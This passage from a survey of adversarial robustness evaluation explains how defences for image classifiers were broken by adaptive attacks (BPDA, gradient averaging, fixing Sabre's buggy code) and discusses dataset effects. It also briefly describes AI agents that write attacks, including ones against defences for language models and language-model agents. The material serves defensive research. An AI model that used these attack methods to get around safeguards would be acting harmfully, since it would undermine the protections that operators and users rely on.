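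Another bad sign is higher accuracy under attack than on clean images, because an attacker could do better by leaving the images unchanged. Li, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Defense Transformers for Counterattacking Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to rotate, scale and shift each image so that a classifier would label it correctly. On CIFAR-10, the system was 90.4% accurate on clean images and 92.3% accurate under FGSM. The network had trained only on adversarial examples, which probably explains why it handled them better. The attacks targeted only the classifier, not the network in front of it.

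A test can show none of these signs and still be wrong. Athalye and colleagues say that the list may not cover every case.

### When an adaptive attack is too weak

Tramèr and colleagues found that designers tried adaptive attacks on almost none of the new defences in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The same researchers then used existing techniques to break thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had passed their designers' adaptive tests. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

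The accuracy of ME-Net, a pixel-dropping defence, fell from 35% to 15% when Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over its random choices. *ME-Net* (2019) reports 92.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and at least 81.8% under several black-box attacks. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), had already suggested testing it with BPDA and gradient averaging combined.

Tramèr and colleagues found reasons to doubt ME-Net's original results. ME-Net's designers had devised two adaptive attacks, but both did worse than PGD with BPDA. An attack made for one defence should beat a general-purpose attack, so these were poorly designed. Two of the black-box attacks were types that work poorly against randomness, so their failure was little evidence that the defence was robust.

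Tramèr and colleagues also investigated why 15% accuracy remained. BPDA treats the cleaned image as a close copy of the original, but ME-Net's reconstruction hardly filled in the missing pixels, so they tried exact gradients through the pixel-dropping step and used BPDA only for the reconstruction. The attack got no stronger. They then attacked the classifier without the transformation, and it still kept about 10% accuracy. Much of the remaining robustness therefore came from training the classifier on damaged images. Removing one part of a defence at a time, known as an ablation, shows how much each part contributes to robustness.

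ME-Net's designers also combined it with adversarial training. The stronger attack reduced that version's accuracy from 50% to 32%, although the same network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone. The combined version probably did worse because the designers had trained it against the weaker attack.

Mixup Inference also looked less robust after a similar correction to its test. This defence blends the incoming image with other images, 60% to 40%, and averages the classifier's outputs over several blends. Its designers ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting adversarial images, which left about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, averaging images that each fail to fool the classifier rarely produces one that succeeds. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran PGD through the blending step itself and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the classifier with no defence.

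An attack can also maximise the wrong objective. Another of the thirteen defences gives every class its own detector and picks the class with the highest score. Its designers tested it with an attack meant to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the right class scores 2 and the best wrong class scores 1. Adding 3 to both scores raises the attacker's objective from 1 to 4 without changing the answer. Tramèr and colleagues call such an objective inconsistent, because even a perfect search for its maximum may not fool the defence. Maximising the highest wrong score minus the right score avoids this problem.

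### Defences that optimise at test time

Some defences run a search or another repeated computation for every image. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine of them, seven of which alter the image. All nine had lower robust accuracy than their designers had reported. The table gives results for six of these seven on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

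| What the defence does to the image | Reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a learned score towards likelier images | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Makes the classifier's outputs agree on two altered copies | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Restores structure that a second network expects | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Makes the image look clean to a detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
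| Raises the classifier's loss over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the classifier's first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |

Three of these defences made an already robust classifier slightly less robust while multiplying its running time. The last one could hardly have improved robustness, because it makes the classifier more confident in its answers without changing them. This flattens the loss so much that attacks relying on the classifier's scores get no useful signal. Croce and colleagues measured 66.6% accuracy both with and without the defence when they used RayS, an attack that uses only the final label.

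Several of the original tests attacked the classifier alone and passed the resulting images to the full defence. This can be misleading with AutoAttack, which by default returns the original image whenever it fails. If the classifier is already robust, most of the images passed to the defence are therefore unaltered. The third defence in the table had 67.0% accuracy under this procedure, 63.9% when given the most damaging attempt for each image, successful or not, and 58.4% when the attack targeted the whole system.

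Testing the second defence in the table required a better gradient, so Croce and colleagues averaged the classifier's gradients over the intermediate images that the search produced, instead of using only the final image. FGSM had often done more damage than PGD in the original tests of this defence, which was already the first warning sign.

The most effective attack differed from one defence to the next, so Croce and colleagues recommend trying several. A tester should transfer adversarial examples from the undefended classifier, run black-box attacks, and attack the full system with several approximate gradients. If the defence makes random choices, the tester should average over them or fix them. RobustBench, the field's standard public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes models that have zero gradients, make random choices or optimise at test time. It therefore excludes many input-transformation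 defences, and each of these needs its own test.

### Sabre and a one-line correction

A programming mistake, like a weak attack, can make a defence look stronger than it is. Sabre, a defence from the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, filters and reconstructs an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Its designers reported that the best attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255 succeeded on 11% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence.

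Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, noticed that a correct test could not have produced some of Sabre's results. Sabre seemed to keep about 93% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, enough to turn any image into a grey square. On a set of spoken commands, its accuracy rose from 83.6% without an attack to 95.7% under PGD. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 guide's checklist and images of these results, and it identified both problems.

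The cause was an unnecessary use of BPDA. Sabre's transformation was already differentiable, but the test code replaced its useful gradient with that of the identity function. After Carlini changed the one line responsible, accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 fell below 5% with the original seven attack steps and to 0% with 100. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, it also fell to 0%.

Sabre's designers then released three more versions of the code, and Carlini attacked each:

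- The second version rounded pixel values, using a supposedly differentiable form of rounding whose gradient pointed the wrong way almost everywhere. BPDA, now necessary, reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% on a network that Carlini had trained with the released code. On MNIST, where the rounding made every pixel black or white, the attack succeeded on only 21% of images.
- The third version rounded values to eight levels inside the denoiser, so the gradient was zero and PGD left 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Carlini skipped the rounding while searching for adversarial examples, restored it for the final test, and measured 0%.
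- The fourth version removed the rounding. PGD now raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of its steps, and accuracy fell to 4%.

The designers replied that they had used BPDA only to ensure the system was differentiable. By "adaptive attacks" they had meant choosing the most suitable of several existing attacks for each image, and they said that designing new attacks was outside the paper's scope. They also excluded gradient-free attacks because they assumed a white-box attacker. Carlini correctly answered that an attacker who can compute a gradient can also ignore it, which is also why the second warning sign is informative.

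The comparison with other defences was flawed too. The Sabre paper reported about 30% accuracy for adversarial training on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, whereas Mądry and colleagues had measured about 90%. Sabre's designers attributed the gap to training with seven-step attacks instead of 40-step ones. The low figure made Sabre's advantage look much larger.

### What a sound report contains

A claim of robustness needs a stated attacker and budget. The slides by Athalye and colleagues give a clear example: 90% accuracy on ImageNet against changes with an L2 norm below 5, made by a white-box attacker. Researchers should also state whether the attacker knows the training data and the system's random choices, and whether a black-box attacker may query the system.

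If a tester runs several attacks, the robust accuracy should count an image as correct only if every attack fails on it:

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ minₐ cᵢₐ,

where n is the number of images and cᵢₐ is 1 if the system labels image i correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. Suppose three attacks each fool 30 images out of 100, and no image appears in more than one group. Each attack on its own leaves 70% accuracy, but an attacker who can choose among them leaves only 10%. For a random defence, the tester should re-run each finished image on fresh random draws, since otherwise an attack that makes many attempts gets credit for lucky ones.

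Tests of defences that can reject an image should report more than a single accuracy figure. MagNet's designers counted every rejected adversarial image as a success, which made accuracy under attack look higher than clean accuracy. A clearer report would give the shares of attacked images that the system labels correctly, labels wrongly and rejects, along with the share of clean images it rejects.

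The report should also show that the attack had converged. A tester can plot accuracy against the number of attack steps, adding steps until the curve is flat, then plot accuracy against the perturbation budget and check that it falls to zero. A flat curve is only a partial check, because an attack with a useless gradient also produces one when it stops improving immediately.

Finally, other people need the code and the trained networks. The paper on Mixup Inference described its adaptive attack in two ways, and Tramèr and colleagues had to read the code to learn which one its designers had run. Nobody could have found the faulty line in Sabre's code from the paper. But released code often stops working. When Carlini and colleagues assembled AutoAdvExBench in 2025, they selected 211 papers with public code and could run the defences from only 46. The others usually failed because of outdated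 software or missing instructions.

### How many images are enough

A test on a sample of images gives an estimate with a margin of error. If a share p of n randomly chosen images survives the attack, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

For p = 0.5 and n = 512, the square root is 0.022 and the margin is 4.3 percentage points either way.

| Test images | Margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|
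| 60 | ±12.7 points |
| 256 | ±6.1 points |
| 512 | ±4.3 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

If researchers test two defences on separate sets of 512 images, the margin of error on the difference is about 6.1 points, so a lead of three or four points is weak evidence that one defence is better. Testing both on the same images usually narrows the margin, because the difficulty of particular images affects both defences. The margin covers only the error that comes from the choice of images, so testing Sabre's original code on even ten million images would not have corrected its wrong result.

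### Tests that still ignore the defence

Tramèr and colleagues advise keeping tests against oblivious attackers, who are unaware of the defence, as a basic check and putting them in an appendix, but such tests still feature prominently. In their 2021 comparison, Li and colleagues measured the HGD denoiser's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at between 87.8% and 90.5% under five attacks that use gradients to change pixel values, none of which took the denoiser into account. Other researchers had reduced HGD's accuracy to 0% on ImageNet three years earlier.

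*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies purification with the roles reversed. Artists add adversarial changes to their pictures to stop image-editing models from altering them, and the attacker uses a purifier to remove the protection. The artist's software computes the changes on one model, and the attacker purifies and edits the picture with others. Zhao and colleagues found that their purifiers undid six kinds of protection, and they say they did not aim for the strongest adaptive attack. Since even an attack not tailored to the protections works, this is good evidence against them. But nobody designed the changes to survive purification, so the result is only weak evidence that the purifiers work as defences.

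*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports very different results from the two kinds of test. It tests transformations on pages from online shops, as an AI agent would see them. Against an attacker who did not know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. An adaptive attack using BPDA and averaging reduced these figures to 8.3% and 12.1%. The tests used only 60 pages, so the 95% interval for JPEG ran from 28.3% to 51.7% before the adaptive attack and from 1.7% to 16.7% after it. These intervals don't overlap, so the fall is clear, but the sample is too small to establish whether noise is better than JPEG. The attack also averaged only two random draws per step, so 12.1% may still overstate the accuracy with noise.

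### Attacks written by AI agents

Designing a separate attack for every defence takes expert time, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that nobody could automate it. AutoAdvExBench, the benchmark in which AI agents broke MagNet, measures how far agents can automate this work. Each agent has 1,000 images to alter within the usual perturbation budgets, and it breaks a defence if it reduces accuracy on them to below half the clean accuracy. The benchmark contains 51 defence implementations from research code and 24 tidier ones from a self-study course.

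The agents worked in four stages. In the first published results, the best agent got 31 of the 51 research implementations running in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, and got FGSM working on 13 and PGD on 11. It never found a remedy when a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction. In one case it got past a non-differentiable step by inventing a gradient that was just the sum of the input pixels. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have.

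In the final 2025 version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues reported that their strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the research implementations and 87% of the course ones. The best single model they named, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% and 79%. AI models have improved a lot since, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do. An agent's failure to break a defence is no better evidence of robustness than any other failed attack, but a designer can now run such an agent cheaply before publishing. The first version of the paper reported a cost of between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence for each attempt.

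Work from 2026 automates parts of the attack. *ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to tune three known image attacks and blend their results. *Claudini* (2026) describes a research agent that devised new white-box attack algorithms against language models, and these beat more than 30 existing methods. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an automated attacker that adapts to ten defences for language-model agents, and reports that tests with fixed attacks often overstate how well those defences work.

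Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that even robustness to small pixel changes, which they call a "toy" problem, remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that many tests of defences still lack rigour. Image classifiers are easier to test than language models because the attacker's aim is clear, the limit on the attacker's changes is a number, and anyone can check whether a label is wrong. With language models, researchers must first agree on what counts as harmful output, there is no natural limit on the attacker's changes, and companies change their models without notice.

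Rando and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the field has become harder because it now tackles real security problems. They reply that papers should state whether they aim to expose a practical danger or advance scientific understanding. For work that aims at understanding, they recommend narrow, precisely defined problems, such as bounded pixel changes, because researchers can measure progress on them.

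## What do results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 tell us?

A defence can look better than it is, even against a well-designed attack, if the test images are unusually easy to protect. MNIST digits are easy to protect because nearly every pixel is close to black or white. CIFAR-10 photographs are harder to protect, but they are so small and blurry that an attacker can sometimes change what people see in them without exceeding the usual limit on perturbation size.

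### Why rounding works on digits

A very simple transformation turns every pixel value into 0 or 1:

g(x) = 0 if x < 0.5, and g(x) = 1 if x ≥ 0.5.

Bit-depth reduction, one of the feature-squeezing filters, rounds each pixel to 0 (black) or 1 (white) when it is taken down to one bit. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel no higher than 0.3 and lower a white one no further than 0.7, so rounding restores both exactly. The attacker can change the rounded value only of pixels that started between 0.2 and 0.8, which in a digit lie mostly along the edges of the pen strokes.

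The values in a CIFAR-10 photograph cover the whole range. If they were evenly spread, a change of 8/255 could push about 6% of them, or some 190 values per image, across a threshold at 0.5. A single bit per value also removes a lot of detail from a photograph, so a defender would probably keep more levels. Three bits give eight levels with seven thresholds between them, and about 44% of the values are then close enough to a threshold for the attacker to push them across. Half of those can cross in the direction the attacker wants and, as with 4-bit colour, the average shift is the same as without the filter.

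Adversarially trained networks learn a similar trick. Mądry and colleagues inspected their robust MNIST networks and found that the first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes

max(αx − β, 0)

for constants α and β. Its output is zero for every pixel value below β/α, so an attacker gains nothing by changing a pixel that starts more than ε below that point. The rest of the network works from three copies of the digit, thresholded at different levels.

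Mądry and colleagues then built these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled these networks on every test image. Schott, Rauber and colleagues had more success in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) with a network that rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 in both training and testing. Against the same set of attacks at a budget of 0.3, this network kept 64% accuracy, compared with 0% for an ordinary network and 88% for the adversarially trained one. Thresholding could therefore account for much of the adversarially trained network's robustness on MNIST, though probably not all.

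### The same task with different pixels

If black-and-white pixels make digits easy to defend, then changing the pixels should change the robustness even when the pictures still show the same things. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, tested this on both datasets. They gave MNIST digits soft grey edges by blurring each image and keeping the brighter of the original and blurred values at every pixel. They pushed CIFAR-10 values towards 0 and 1 with the formula

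x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p).

At p = 2, the photograph is unchanged. At p = 16, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.91, and as p grows, every value approaches 0 or 1. Ding and colleagues trained new networks on each version of the data and attacked the altered images.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave 43.2% robust accuracy with the original photographs and 79.7% at p = 16, while the clean accuracy of the same networks fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. Moving the pixel values towards the middle of the range, with p = 1, lowered robust accuracy to 33.0%. Grey edges also lowered robust accuracy on MNIST. Networks with ordinary training were about equally accurate on all the MNIST versions, and on the CIFAR-10 versions up to p = 16, so the tasks themselves had not become much easier or harder.

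Saturating photographs is not a defence, however. In these tests the attacker changed the images after they were saturated. A defender who saturated incoming photographs would also magnify the attacker's changes. At p = 16, for example, a value that an attacker has moved from 0.5 to 0.531 comes out at 0.85.

Ding and colleagues also compared Fashion-MNIST with a version that kept only the outlines of the clothes, using the same training and attack settings as for MNIST.

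| Dataset | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST outlines | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The outlines are harder to classify but much easier to protect, so a dataset with a higher error rate is not necessarily a tougher test of a defence. Ordinary Fashion-MNIST images are a tougher test than digits. In Defense-GAN's own evaluation, accuracy under a black-box attack fell from 93.1% on digits to 51.3% on Fashion-MNIST.

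Ding and colleagues give an example of two tasks that a classifier can solve perfectly without an attacker, but that differ greatly in difficulty with one. Suppose an image has 3,072 random values, evenly spread from 0 to 1. If the label depends only on whether one particular value exceeds 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change the label for about 6% of images. If it depends on whether the average of all the values exceeds 0.5, the attacker can change the label for at least 92% of images, because the average is nearly always very close to 0.5.

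Ding and colleagues looked for a simple cause of the differences on real images but found none. Saturated images leave an attacker less room to change pixels within the valid range, but allowing changes outside that range did not have the effect this explanation predicts. Saturation also moves the classes further apart, but when they rescaled three versions of MNIST to have the same distance between classes, robustness still rose from 91.3% with grey edges to 94.6% with the original digits and 98.6% with black-and-white ones.

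Most of these figures come from PGD alone, which can miss adversarial examples when a network thresholds its inputs. The evidence is firmer for black-and-white digits, on which Ding and colleagues trained a network with a provable guarantee. Its certified error under attack was 3.00%, compared with 37.70% for the same method on the original MNIST.

### Detectors that worked on digits

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded every one. Several that had looked good on MNIST failed on CIFAR-10 even against an attacker who didn't know about them. The last column of the table gives the average L2 change an adaptive attack needed on MNIST. Fooling the classifier without also evading a detector took 2.05.

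| Detector | Oblivious attack, MNIST | Oblivious attack, CIFAR-10 | Adaptive attack, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | caught 98.5% | caught 70%, with 40% false alarms | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | caught 98% | caught 70%, with 40% false alarms | 2.31 |
| Kernel density | effective | ineffective | 3.81 |
| Disagreement under dropout | caught 75% | caught 95% | 3.68 |

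Kernel density estimation compares an image's values in the classifier's last hidden layer with those of training images from the class the classifier assigned to it. On MNIST, adversarial digits matched their assigned class poorly. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial photographs matched better than the originals did, so no threshold could have made the detector useful.

Another detector used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of fixed patterns, ordered from those that vary most across the dataset to those that vary least. The last patterns contributed far more to adversarial digits than to ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank border around each digit. Border pixels are nearly always exactly 0, and the last 74 patterns, which describe mainly the border, account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images. The attack had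 put faint grey values there. The detector therefore relied on a quirk of how MNIST was made, and an attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the detector could not distinguish adversarial photographs from ordinary ones.

A related defence gave the classifier only the first few principal components of each MNIST image. With 25 components, a simple fully connected network needed almost three times as much distortion to fool as one that used all 784. The 25-component network was still easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network, and reconstructing the digits from 25 components for a convolutional network made no difference to robustness. The original gain came from comparing the defence with a weak classifier.

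The dropout detector, which switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the answers still agree, is an exception to the general pattern. It caught more attacks on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Evading it on CIFAR-10 took about five times the usual change to the image, though Carlini and Wagner say the change was still imperceptible. A detector that does poorly on digits can therefore do better on photographs, but among these ten detectors it was much more common for a good result on digits not to carry over to photographs. They recommended testing on more than MNIST.

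### Has anyone solved MNIST?

By 2018, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was so accurate at a perturbation budget of 0.3 that MNIST seemed close to solved, but Schott and colleagues disagreed. They wanted a network with at least 99% clean accuracy whose adversarial examples looked to people as if they could belong to either class. They attacked several networks in three norms and, for each norm, counted an image as correctly classified only if every attack failed.

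| Network | Clean | L∞, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Rounding to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarial training (L∞) | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS with rounding | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The adversarially trained network was the easiest to fool by changing a few pixels. Four were typically enough, compared with nine for the ordinary network. Thresholds explain this well, since they don't protect against a pixel that changes from black to white.

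The L2 result also corrected an earlier measurement. Mądry and colleagues had tested their network with PGD and reported that it resisted large L2 changes. In the new tests, the network kept 88% accuracy under an iterative gradient attack but 37% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final answers. The typical L2 change needed to fool the network was 1.4, while the earlier test had suggested more than 5.

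ABS, short for analysis by synthesis, is the network that Schott and colleagues proposed. It has a separate generative model for each digit. To classify an image x, it searches each model for the latent code z that best explains the image and gives class c the score

max over z: −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z),

where G_c(z) is the image that the model for class c produces and the penalty is larger for unusual codes. The class with the highest score wins. Defense-GAN also searches for a matching generated image, but then passes it to an ordinary classifier, which an attacker can fool. ABS has no such classifier.

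Schott and colleagues acknowledged that the search blocks gradients, so they wrote an attack specifically for ABS and also used gradient-free attacks. They also proved a lower bound on the L2 distance to an adversarial example, but it averages only 0.69, well below the 2.3 that their best attacks typically needed. The approach also depends heavily on simple images. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of clean photographs correctly.

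The usual MNIST budget is also large enough to change the digit that people see in some images, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They matched each digit with the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used the budget to make the first resemble the second. Forty people then labelled the results. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 21 of the 100 images. At 0.4, they did so for 37% of images, and for 88% of images that one of the researchers had altered by hand.

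Standard tests count a network as right if it keeps the original label, even when people see another digit in the altered image. On the images that people relabelled at a perturbation limit of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with them 33% of the time and the adversarially trained network never did. Another network was proven to keep the original label on 87% of test images at a limit of 0.4. The proof was correct, but the network agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-altered images.

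Both groups conclude that MNIST is unsolved. Schott and colleagues found networks that react to changes people ignore, whereas Tramèr and colleagues found nearly the opposite problem, networks that miss changes a person would see. The first criticism is well supported at the limits in the table. People gave a digit a different label only after about 25 pixels were altered, twice the limit of 12, so a network that fails at four pixels has a real weakness. But a network can also be too resistant. ABS with rounding typically kept its answer until 36 pixels were altered, more than people needed. A transformation that undid every change of up to 0.3 would have the same fault, because when such a change had turned a 3 into a genuine 5, it would sometimes turn the digit back into a 3.

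### How well do people do on attacked CIFAR-10 images?

CIFAR-10's budget of 8/255 is much smaller than MNIST's, and an attack of that size on an ordinary network is hard to see, but attacks on robust networks look different. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack on the most robust network they had trained. The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to label the attacked versions.

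The people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly on average, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. If people labelled all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%. They also got more than a tenth of the same 2,629 images wrong before the attack, so some were ambiguous, or perhaps mislabelled, to begin with.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example by seeing a different animal. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

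Three labellers from the research team are a small and unrepresentative sample. The attack also targeted the network, so the 90.5% doesn't measure how well people would label images designed to fool them. Even so, the result makes 100% a poor target for robust accuracy at 8/255. This matters little for a purifier that scores 50%, but it would matter a great deal when comparing two defences that both scored close to 90%.

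### How far adversarial training has come

The network in that study has 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adversarial training had reached 45.8% robust accuracy against PGD in 2017 and 70.7% against AutoAttack in 2023. Progress since then has been slow, and in 2026 Brau and colleagues still gave 74% as the best result. Many published networks score much lower. The robust networks in *VanillaBench* (2026) range from 27% to 64% in robust accuracy and from 82% to 94% in clean accuracy, while the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier it compares them with reaches 99.4% on clean images.

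Purifiers still trail adversarially trained networks. DiffPure keeps roughly 46% to 51% accuracy when the attacker has one attempt, and Dou and colleagues report 62.1% for AMRM-Pure. PurSAMERE's 67.9% comes from an attack that uses a crude approximation of the gradient. The purifiers' figures are also less reliable, because testers usually attack only a few hundred images and must handle long or random computations. An adversarially trained network is a single differentiable classifier, so AutoAttack can run on the full test set without modification.

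For accuracy at 8/255, generative models have so far been more useful for making training images than for cleaning attacked ones. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million samples, with one real image for every seven generated ones. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%. Classifiers trained this way also run only once per image.

More computing power alone will probably not finish the job. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on datasets of different sizes and qualities, then fitted the loss to the formula

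L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. In their main version, B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. With perfect generated images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, close to their estimate for people. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat over 10²¹ for their best network.

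That prediction extrapolates across more than eight powers of ten, for one family of networks and one training method. A better method could make it irrelevant. The agreement between the predicted ceiling and the human figure is suggestive, but both numbers are rough.

### Do the rankings hold on larger images?

Even a small change of dataset can change how defences rank. *Robust Alignment* (2026) includes results for three earlier training methods, AWP, SOVR and RPAT, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. Under AutoAttack, RPAT ranks first, AWP second and SOVR third on both datasets. But when the paper averages clean and robust accuracy, SOVR is slightly ahead of AWP on CIFAR-10 (65.65 against 65.60) and behind it on CIFAR-100 (38.2 against 39.6).

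Larger images also give the attacker more values to coordinate. For n values, a coordinated change has an advantage of about √n over random noise. That is 28 for an MNIST digit, 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. A random transformation that stops an attack on a digit may therefore do little against one on a large photograph.

Sitawarin and colleagues found that adversarial training beat random transformations by 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 31 on Imagenette, which has larger photographs. The CIFAR-10 results gave the same order but understated the gap on Imagenette. The perturbation budget was also larger on Imagenette, which may account for some of the difference.

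The question of which changes a classifier should ignore also arises with large photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a change of L2 length 19. Random noise of the same length was invisible, but a classifier that ignored every change of that length would miss the pineapple. They expect the same difficulty in any dataset with small objects, because an attacker can cover one with a change of small L2 length.

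Rankings at 8/255 do not reliably predict rankings under other kinds of attack, even on CIFAR-10. In the tests that *ADBM* reports, the best adversarially trained network was far more accurate than a purifier under an L∞ attack but far less accurate under an L1 attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, runs attacks in three norms for this reason. Accuracy at 8/255 on small photographs also gives no estimate of robustness to physical attacks, such as a sticker on a road sign, which can change the pixels it covers by any amount and has to work from many angles and distances.

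### Why researchers still use small images

Small datasets make it practical to run strong attacks. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, and the computation a typical convolutional network needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. A PGD attack with 100 steps on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes a million gradient computations. Ordinary research hardware can handle this for a classifier, but not for a long diffusion process. On larger images, testers often have to use fewer steps or fewer images, either of which makes a defence harder to judge.

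Training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 takes little compute, which makes controlled experiments possible. Ding and colleagues could train a new network for every version of their data, and Bartoldson and colleagues completed hundreds of training runs. Tramèr and colleagues called MNIST a poor choice in some ways but used it because it was the only vision task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness.

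The strongest argument for testing on small images is that researchers can refute a defence quickly. If a transformation fails against small changes to CIFAR-10 photographs, its designer needs a specific reason to expect better on larger images. A success is weaker evidence than a failure, particularly on MNIST, where rounding alone kept 64% accuracy. An MNIST result is more informative if the designer includes rounding as a baseline and tests attacks in more than one norm.

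Recent papers differ in how far they go beyond small images. *AMRM-Pure* reports results on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house numbers. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) bases its main results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and *Auto-ART* validates its tests on ten CIFAR-10 networks. These are too few papers to estimate what share of those from 2025 and 2026 rely on small images alone. *Robust Alignment* uses CIFAR-100 to compare nine related methods with its own, partly because the dataset was expected to match large-scale practice better, but CIFAR-100 photographs are still only 32 pixels wide.
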